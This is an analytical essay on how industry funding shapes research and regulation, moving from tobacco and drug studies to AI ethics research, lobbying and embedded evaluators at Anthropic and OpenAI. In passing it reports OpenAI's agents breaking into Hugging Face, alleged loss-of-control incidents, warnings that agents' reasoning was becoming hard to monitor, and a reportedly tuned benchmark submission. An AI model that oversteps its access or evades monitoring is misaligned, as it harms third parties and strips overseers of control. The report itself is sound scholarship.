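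Some cardiologists, led by Bernard Lown at Harvard, wanted to test whether patients who took drugs for irregular heartbeats lived longer, which would take years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the second group. Its members published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their method became the standard one. When Robert Winkle, a researcher the companies had been funding, noticed potentially deadly side effects, they cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

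Morganroth recommended the same method before and after the companies funded him, so they hadn't corrupted him. To test whether selection alone could mislead a whole field, Holman and Bruner simulated one in which money never affects anyone's judgement. It works as follows:

1. Twenty researchers choose between withholding a drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving it, which succeeds 45% of the time.
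2. Each has a slightly different way of measuring success, so some methods make the drug look better than it is.
3. In every round, they run trials of the option they think better, share the results and update their beliefs.
4. Occasionally one of them leaves. The newcomer learns the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one.
5. A company gives money to anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a set amount, and the money lets that person run more trials.

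Company funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger grants strengthened this effect. Funded researchers produced more of the evidence that everyone else relied on and trained more of the next generation. The effect disappeared if all the researchers measured success in the same way, because the company then had nobody to favour. Industrial selection should therefore matter most in young fields that have not agreed on their methods.

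### Publishing and sharing selectively

Suppose a product causes harm, and twenty teams test it in small, honest studies. Each study has a 30% chance of missing the harm through bad luck. On average, fourteen will find the harm and six will find nothing, and the manufacturer shows a regulator only those six.

A regulator who believes these six studies are the only ones can compare two explanations. If the product is harmful, the chance that all six miss the harm is 0.3^6, or about 1 in 1,400. If the product is harmless and each study has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that all six find nothing is 0.95^6, or about 74%. The six results are therefore about 1,000 times as likely if the product is harmless. Even a regulator who began 90% sure that the product was harmful would now put the probability below 1%. All twenty results together, however, would be more than ten trillion times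 as likely if the product is harmful.

Nobody has lied about any result. The regulator wrongly treated the six studies as a fair sample, and could have avoided this by finding out how many had been done. If the product were harmless, about nineteen of the twenty studies should have found no harm, so having only six such studies to show is a sign of harm.

Drug companies have done something similar with antidepressants. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the versions published in journals. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, they had published only three as failures and 11 in a form that made them look successful, while 22 were never published. The FDA had seen all the results because companies must submit them, but a doctor who relied on the journals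 would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded.

An industry can also delay regulation by publicising other people's studies instead of running its own. In 1954 the tobacco committee sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how well this strategy could work.

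In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. At first they don't know whether the new one is better or worse. Those who think it better try it on some patients each round, share the results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policymakers run no trials and begin by doubting the new treatment. Each listens to some of the scientists, and all hear from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result in which the new treatment did badly and none in which it did well. Under many settings, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

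This happens most easily when studies are small. Each patient who does well on the new treatment multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22, and each who does badly divides them by the same amount, so the final odds depend only on how far good outcomes outnumber bad ones. In an average trial of ten patients, there is one more good outcome than bad. But in about 26% of such trials, bad outcomes outnumber good ones, by three on average. With twenty scientists each running one trial a round, the propagandist has about five of these trials to share, with a total of nearly 16 more bad outcomes than good. A policymaker has to listen to at least 16 of the twenty scientists to outweigh them. If the same 200 patients took part in two trials of 100 instead, listening to one of the two scientists would be enough.

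Adding more scientists doesn't help a policymaker who still listens to the same number of them, because the new scientists also produce misleading results that industry propagandists can share. An industry that runs its own studies can mislead most effectively by making them as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so in which the treatment failed, whereas a single study of all 1,000 would almost never produce a misleading result. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing independent scientists' results is often a better strategy for the industry, because it costs less and readers can't dismiss the studies as industry work.

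Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. When a journalist in the model reported one result for each side in every round, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen all the evidence.

Policymakers in the model are more naive than most real regulators. They accept every result at face value, and they count a trial twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern stayed much the same. A regulator who gave less weight to research from companies would do better, but might undervalue their sound research.

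### Supplying experts to lawmakers

Legislators and officials seldom read the studies, so they depend on witnesses and advisers. Around 2000 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, for a report on tobacco products that might be less harmful. Industry scientists could not sit on the institute's committee. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* quotes a letter that still offered the industry's expertise and a list of its publications. Canada had allowed industry scientists onto two similar committees in the 1990s. Their minority opinions, which disputed widely accepted facts, appeared directly under the majority's conclusions.

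Some experts have hidden whom they worked for. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes how the company secretly wrote reports published under other names. The reports' editor, J. J. Boddewyn, did not disclose his industry ties in the 1983 and 1986 editions. He also agreed to testify to a parliamentary committee in New Zealand for $10,000 plus expenses.

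An industry-funded expert is probably more persuasive when the funding is secret, but an industry can also make its case openly. Tobacco companies, for example, openly gave evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into e-cigarettes. In *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons*, a participant defends this, arguing that a committee should hear a company's case while remembering that the company has interests of its own. Companies do know things about their products that nobody else does, but a committee can judge what they say only if it also has advisers who understand the subject and don't depend on the industry.

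### Lending respectability to self-regulation

An industry with a research programme can tell legislators that it is already dealing with the problem. The tobacco industry awarded grants through a board of independent scientists. *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* (Warner, 1991) reports that the board never publicly opposed the industry's position on smoking, and that knowledgeable observers thought the industry kept it to reinforce public doubt. Its members could reinforce that doubt even if they chose good projects, because their involvement suggested that scientists had not yet settled the question.

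Voluntary codes gain credibility in the same way. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew these codes were ineffective. The companies promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments. After British companies agreed to restrict marketing that reached children, researchers found that children were still seeing a great deal of it. A government that accepts a voluntary code can protect itself by setting a target and a deadline in advance and committing to legislate if the industry misses them.

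### How much sponsorship changes the evidence

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero studied why reviews of research on passive smoking disagreed. They had assessors rate the quality of 106 reviews without knowing who wrote them. Of the 31 reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The reviews' quality, topic, year and peer-review status did not explain the difference. The study can't show whether industry money changed the authors' opinions or the industry recruited people who already doubted the harm, but in either case authors with industry links wrote most of the reviews that found no harm.

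Tobacco may be an extreme case. In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published a review of drug and medical device research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with others.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 times as often | 1.17–1.37 |
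| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions that match the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70–0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 times as often | 1.05–1.50 |

If half of independent studies favoured a drug, for example, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to show a difference. An earlier version of the review, summarised in AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, found almost the same ratio for effectiveness, 1.24. The gap is much smaller than in the passive-smoking reviews. Drug companies have to satisfy a regulator that can inspect their data, but no regulator checks the conclusions of a review article.

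### Better trials and unwelcome findings

Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Companies drop weak drugs early, so the ones that reach a large trial are more likely to work. They can also afford well-run trials. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, in which patients or doctors did not know who was getting the treatment. On the other standard checks for bias, they did about as well as other studies.

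These explanations don't cover everything. A better drug could explain better results, but not why a study's conclusions would match its results less often. Trials that compare two companies' drugs provide another test, because the two drugs can't each be better than the other. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined such trials of antipsychotic drugs and found that 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. A company can report its data honestly and still get this result by choosing a less effective dose of the rival's drug or the measure on which its own drug does best. The usual checks would miss this because they assess how well researchers ran a trial, not whether it was the right trial to run.

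Industry research has also exposed dangers. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after one of its own trials showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many of the researchers companies had paid to study the heartbeat drugs helped lead the trial that proved the drugs deadly. The tobacco companies' chemists also did good work, but their employers kept it private. Banning companies from doing safety research would lose findings like these and leave taxpayers to pay for the trials. A regulator gains more by requiring companies to report what they find.

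### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Registration has some of the best evidence behind it. Researchers publicly record a study and the outcome they will measure before it begins, so others can tell if the study is never published or its aim changes, although this doesn't help with studies that nobody proposes. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large, US government-funded trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Other things changed over those years, and these were not mainly industry trials, but the drop suggests that researchers had been picking whichever outcome looked best.

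Compulsory reporting to a regulator goes further, because the regulator gets the data as well as the list of studies. The antidepressant case shows that such reporting informs the regulator, but that doctors and the public benefit only if the regulator publishes what it receives.

The evidence for disclosing who paid for research is weaker. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial as when the government had, but they marked down rigorous company-funded trials as much as poor ones. In a later experiment at a medical journal, peer reviewers who saw the authors' conflicts of interest rated papers no differently from reviewers who did not. TranspariMED (2017) reports that journals often fail to enforce their rules on stating what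 a sponsor did, so many readers never get this information.

Public funding can help, depending on how it is allocated. Holman and Bruner added a government funder to their simulation. When it supported the most productive researchers, the field became less accurate, because company funding had already raised the output of the researchers companies favoured. The field became much more accurate when the funder ignored work that companies had paid for. In the models, a few large studies are also better than many small ones, and Weatherall and colleagues suggest that scientists could combine small studies before publishing them. These recommendations rest on simulations, though the advantage of large studies also follows from basic statistics.

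Some journals refuse research that tobacco companies have paid for. A 2017 review of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal, cited in the reference work Tobacco in Australia, found that 76% of papers with industry authors reached conclusions that suited the industry and none reached an unfavourable one. Refusal keeps such papers out of the best-known journals, but companies can publish elsewhere. Courts and governments have also closed research bodies. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two others, and Kessler's ruling barred American companies from re-creating them. These closures did not end the industry's involvement in science. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* describes how two large tobacco companies have since taken part in scientific conferences.

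Independent reviews of all the evidence did the most to settle whether smoking is harmful. The surgeon general chose his advisory committee from a list of about 150 scientists and let several organisations, including the tobacco industry's institute, strike off any name they objected to. He also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the question. When the committee reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, the industry could hardly claim that its opponents had picked the members.

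## Whether industry funding weakens AI regulation

Technology companies pay for much of the university research on AI, including research on its harms. Critics say this money has weakened regulation, as tobacco money once did. To prove this, they would have to show three things. They have good evidence that researchers depend on the industry, less evidence that this dependence changes what researchers study or conclude, and very little evidence that the changed research has led legislators to write weaker rules.

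### "Ethical AI" at MIT

In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, December 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits on what they sold. The article describes Ochigame's 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in a group led by the lab's director, Joichi Ito. Ochigame left in August 2019, when Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

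On this account, a government can leave ethics to companies' voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict the technology itself. Companies tend to accept voluntary principles and mild adjustments but oppose restrictions. In 2019 San Francisco and three other American cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws requiring measures such as tests for bias. Research on fairer facial recognition helps the case for milder laws, even if the researcher never mentions legislation, because it makes bias look like a fault that engineers can fix.

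Ochigame's most detailed example is the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and the Media Lab joined. In 2018 the partnership's staff drafted advice to California officials on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use such software at all, but the draft listed minimum requirements for using it responsibly. After they objected, the staff added that many experts thought courts should never detain anyone based on a risk score alone. Ito complained privately that the partnership would "water down" the lab's warnings, but the lab remained a member.

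Ochigame was present and quotes internal emails, which gives the account more direct evidence than most critics of the industry can offer. But it covers only one laboratory, and Ochigame had volunteered with a prison-abolition group that opposed the bail software. None of the partnership's major companies sold such software, so they had no direct profit to protect. They may have cared about the precedent, or the staff may have believed that better software was the answer. Most of the $27 million fund behind the lab's ethics projects came from two technology investors, Reid Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar, rather than from companies. Omidyar also funds The Intercept.

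### How many researchers have industry ties

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) tried to measure how common ties to large technology companies are among computer science professors. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 research professors in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Huawei and OpenAI. They counted grants and awards as direct funding. Under a wider definition, they also counted company money for a professor's graduate studies and any past job, consultancy or internship.

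| Group | Direct funding, where known | Any tie, where known | Any tie, possible range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47–91% |
| 49 who had published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65–98% |

The last column allows for the professors whose histories Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish. The low figure assumes that none of them had a tie, and the high figure assumes that all of them did. Other writers often leave out this uncertainty. In *Smokescreen*, an article on how industry influences the evidence about AI, Hiscott (2025) presents the 97% as if it covered every ethics professor in the sample, although a third of them had unknown histories. Even the low figure of 65% is large, but the sample came from four wealthy universities close to the industry, which may not represent other universities.

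Among professors whose funding is known, 58% of those who wrote about ethics had direct industry funding, the same share as AI professors in general. Companies therefore don't seem to have singled out ethicists. They fund AI research widely, and people who write about its ethics tend to come from the same departments.

Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Ten had at least one author with a past or present financial link to the companies.

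None of these figures shows that anybody changed a conclusion. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, and would have struggled to, with only one ethics professor known to have no ties. Research on passive smoking could make that comparison because many reviewers had no link to tobacco companies. Abdalla and Abdalla also do not accuse the companies of trying to manipulate universities, because nobody has forced them to release their files, as courts forced the tobacco industry to. They argue that researchers who need grants will adjust their proposals to suit funders without being asked. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), Abdalla says that the companies are not "evil per se" but work within a system that rewards profit.

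Abdalla and Abdalla chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke. Early readers had been sure that peer review would catch any bias, so the researchers asked whether they would say the same about tobacco research. But Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the comparison is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much harder to trace damage to democracy back to an algorithm than a death to cigarettes.

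### What researchers choose to study

Four researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, reviewed the later literature in a paper that appeared online in December 2025. Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025), in *Irresponsible AI*, collect several signs that companies have moved to the centre of the field:

- In one study of papers from two leading conferences, the share with an author from a big technology company rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19.
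- The share of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020.
- Seven of the 12 board members of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had corporate affiliations in 2025.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues argue that the companies have used this position to set the field's agenda. In their view, researchers now concentrate on making models larger and more general because the companies own the data and chips this requires. They think smaller, specialized systems would do less social and environmental harm but would give the companies less of an advantage.

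The figures show that companies are involved throughout the field, but they don't show what researchers would have done without them. Researchers might have moved to larger models anyway, because larger models worked much better and independent scientists tend to follow a method that works. A fairer test would compare similar researchers before and after they took industry money, or universities that gained public computing power with those that did not.

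The evidence of steering is more direct inside the companies. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before writing on certain topics. These instructions could also affect outside scientists who write papers with Google's staff.

Companies can also steer research by encouraging people who already want to do work that suits the company, as drug companies did with the cardiologists whose methods made their drugs look good. Cynthia Dwork, who led a founding paper on fair algorithms at Microsoft in 2012, told Ochigame that discriminatory advertising had long worried her. Her managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was building an advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame thinks her intentions were honest. She was studying a real problem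 and might well have studied it anyway, but with less support.

Such selection probably matters more in AI safety than in medicine, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model is safe. Hiscott notes that companies do much of the safety research themselves and have published less of what they find since about 2020. They often test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. She cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to one benchmark and released a different version to the public.

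### From research to law

A group led by Abeba Birhane at Trinity College Dublin studied how companies influence AI regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns, drawn from earlier research and ten months of weekly meetings to discuss news reports. The patterns include lobbying, political donations, paying for research, hyping a technology and punishing whistleblowers. Two of them are things governments do, such as repeating the industry's arguments and ignoring everyone else's.

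They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private discussion group. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. Two team members read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate or knowledge, followed by breaking existing laws or interpreting them in disputed ways. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument that seemed to justify such conduct. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by the argument that rules are needless red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, including the race with other countries, came third.

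Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the researchers had shared with one another but in only 3% of the Reuters sample, so the shared articles are weak evidence of how common lobbying is. The Reuters figure is probably too low, because companies do much of their lobbying in private. The two readers also found it hard to recognise the patterns consistently. Before discussion, they had marked exactly the same patterns in 21 articles and had no patterns in common in 35.

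Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure whether any of this conduct changed a law. They still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and Trinity College Dublin's press release, *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026), describes a threat to the rule of law. The researchers' list is useful for knowing what to look for, but a count of news reports cannot support such strong conclusions.

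The European Union relaxed its timetable for the AI Act after companies complained. The regulation that postponed and simplified parts of the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the references in *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators can learn from applying the Act. But technical standards were also late, and the companies had made their case openly. Nobody has shown that research they paid for was decisive.

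To trace a weaker law to funded research, an investigator would have to find out which studies legislators relied on, who paid for them, and what the legislators would have done without them. The nearest examples concern competition law. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a professor with indirect Google funding who criticised the antitrust case against the company and then joined the Federal Trade Commission, which later dropped the case. This proves little, since regulators drop cases for many reasons. They also report that Eric Schmidt, then at Google, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. The letter shows that a company used research it had funded to try to persuade legislators, but not that it succeeded.

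### Whether warnings of extinction help the industry

Critics also disagree about which message the industry wants legislators to hear. Tobacco companies played down the danger of their product and asked for more research, but the heads of several AI companies have said that theirs might destroy humanity. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) considers this a new way of avoiding regulation. In this view, talk of a future catastrophe makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the people who build AI can control it.

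Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, but none of them stopped work. That May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later.

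Other explanations fit these dates just as well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so officials may have added new risks to their lists because the technology had improved. A company that expected its rivals to carry on had little reason to stop alone, even if its warning was sincere. Kayser-Bril offers no proof that the executives agreed on a strategy, and thinks they more likely noticed that the argument worked and kept using it.

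Hiscott, by contrast, thinks the industry's influence hinders regulation. Opponents of safety rules say there is too little proof that AI could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. But companies control much of the evidence that could settle the question, and they have an incentive to find and publish less of it. She quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

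If companies raised extinction risk mainly to resist regulation, they should raise it when they oppose a law. Birhane and colleagues sorted the arguments against regulation they found into 11 groups, none of which was existential risk, although about a quarter of their articles came from the months around the 2023 British summit, where extreme risks were a main subject. The arguments were the usual ones about innovation, red tape and competitiveness. This favours Hiscott's account, but not decisively, because an executive who wanted to change the subject would talk about extinction instead of the law, and researchers looking for arguments against regulation might not count that as one.

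Companies' actions on particular laws are better evidence than the open letters they sign. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic signed the May 2023 warning about extinction from AI, but Anthropic later backed state safety laws and pro-regulation candidates, while OpenAI's president helped fund the industry's political allies. The companies also did not invent the idea of extinction from advanced technology, which Bostrom was writing about in 2002, years before either company existed.

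The AI Act gives Kayser-Bril some support. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which deal mostly with present harms, but not its duties for developers of general-purpose models. A successful diversion could explain this, but so could late technical standards.

Internal documents would be better evidence than any of these comparisons, especially if they showed that executives chose which risks to discuss based on which laws they feared. Lawsuits brought such documents to light about tobacco and may do the same for AI. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

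Both accounts can be true. One company might stress extreme risks while another denies them, and a single company might warn of catastrophe at a summit and then question the evidence when a legislator proposes a specific rule. An executive may also sincerely fear a disaster and benefit from warning of it, because that makes the product sound powerful. Legislators can ask whether the company would accept a binding rule that someone else drafted, without having to decide which motive is stronger.

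### Judging work by who paid for it

*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, responds to an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose industry ties. An argument can be sound whoever paid for it, and readers can check the reasoning in a philosophy paper, whereas they can't tell from a scientific paper whether the researchers left out inconvenient results. But the essay still supports disclosure, because funding goes to some questions and not others, which can skew a whole literature even if every article in it is sound.

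The essay mainly objects that critics single out industry. Most philosophical work on AI is hostile to it, and journals are far more likely to publish criticism than praise, so a few industry-funded enthusiasts may make the literature more balanced. Foundations also have agendas. The Mellon Foundation, which dominates American funding for the humanities, decided in 2020 to prioritize social justice in all its grants, and academics have reported twisting their projects to fit. The essay's author had a grant from the John Templeton Foundation, and Birhane's laboratory has grants from the MacArthur Foundation and a group within Omidyar's network.

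This defence works better for philosophy than for technical safety research, where the companies employ many of the researchers and control the systems they study. If a company's scientists report that its model cannot help make a weapon, outsiders can't check this just by reading the argument, because they need access to the model.

Google itself has questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, an American group that criticised the company, because Oracle, a rival, had helped to pay for it. Oracle's funding was a good reason to examine the group's evidence closely, but it did not show that the evidence was wrong.

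People paid by the industry can also favour strict rules, as Carlsmith does while working at Anthropic. Birhane and colleagues presented their attack on the industry at an academic conference that Google, Microsoft and Facebook have sponsored. Sponsorship evidently doesn't silence everyone, though a company can tolerate critics whose proposals have little chance of becoming law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

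Researchers who take no money from an AI company may still depend on it for access. A trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed how valuable that access can be to METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions beyond what the report disclosed.

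On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving METR's staff much the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. It adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

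According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR may publicly question a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

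OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose the research organisations METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, along with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask for delays. ITPro reports that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit, although it will publish some findings.

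| Evaluator | What it can examine | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Narrow removals, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Whether SecureBio may publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and safety records, for four months | What to withhold, and which staff Apollo can speak to |
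| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, for six weeks | Which models, documents and researchers Transluce can use |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company has the final say on much of what the investigators see. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check the magazine's account, but the announcements state the restrictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

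The restrictions are less damaging if readers know about them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work. Readers can then discount a reassuring result if Apollo could not look in the most worrying places, though they still won't know what it would have found there.

Lack of time can limit an evaluator as much as secrecy can. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Their report still revealed the scale of the incident, so even short visits can be useful.

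Both companies choose their evaluators, and Reuters reports that both had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Industrial selection could therefore work here too. If a company invites back only the more lenient evaluators, its reports will become more reassuring even though no evaluator has changed its views. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may also soften a finding without being asked. There is no evidence yet that either has happened, but these arrangements are too new to have a track record.

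### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives each side's account.

The researchers believe that OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He had been warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and believes he was really fired for those warnings. Balesni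 says managers told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company describes a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also says it remains committed to admitting outside assessors.

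Outsiders can't judge between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published the investigation. Companies have real secrets, and a safety researcher could mishandle them. But technical details can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, so an employee who helps an evaluator may break a confidentiality rule without meaning to. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, which counts against that fear, but the terms were narrower than METR wanted.

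Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees more cautious, as the three researchers said they feared. METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff, which would protect people who have something awkward to say. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI choose which employees Apollo's evaluators meet, so a worried employee may never get to speak to them.

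### Public money and public institutes

Hiscott proposes creating research institutes independent of the industry and requiring developers to register their models and report risky behaviour. Public funding would remove the institutes' most obvious conflict of interest but leave others. Governments hope AI will bring growth and military strength, and a minister who has promised an AI boom may not welcome a public institute's warning. Birhane and colleagues found officials repeating the industry's arguments about competitiveness.

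An institute that gets only part of its money from industry may still face some of the pressure that comes with industry funding. The Vector Institute in Toronto gets about two-thirds of its money from governments and the rest from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla say it has been largely silent about the ethical problems of its corporate funders. They accept there may be other reasons for this, but doubt that any institute could ignore the risk of losing a third of its income. Mohamed Abdalla was affiliated with Vector when he published the criticism.

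A public funder can also reinforce the industry's influence without taking its money. Hiscott cites a 2024 study which found that AI papers written only by industry researchers were about 73% more likely to be highly cited than papers written only by academics. A government that gave grants to the most cited researchers would therefore tend to support the lines of research that companies favour. Holman and Bruner's remedy for drug research is a public funder that ignores work companies have paid for. This would be hard to apply in AI because so much of the field has industry ties.

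Public funding is the direct alternative to industry funding. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, and its staff are public employees, so it doesn't need companies' money. But it has relied on voluntary agreements with companies to test their unreleased models.

A public institute could test AI models on a smaller budget than OpenAI's, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, but it would need a legal right of access to developers' models, records and staff. A government could charge developers for the inspections but choose the inspectors itself. Companies could still object to a particular inspector on security grounds, much as the Tobacco Institute could strike names from the surgeon general's list of committee candidates in the 1960s but could not choose the members.

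## When regulation is most needed

Even a government with its own inspectors has to decide when to act. It may forbid the wrong thing if it acts before anyone understands a technology. But if it waits until the harm is obvious, it has to overcome resistance from companies, workers and customers who can no longer easily do without the technology.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government could easily change a technology's course early on, but it knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". A town council in 1900 could have kept cars out of the centre with a by-law, but it had no reason to. By 1960 it had plenty of reasons, but people had chosen their homes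 and jobs assuming they could drive.

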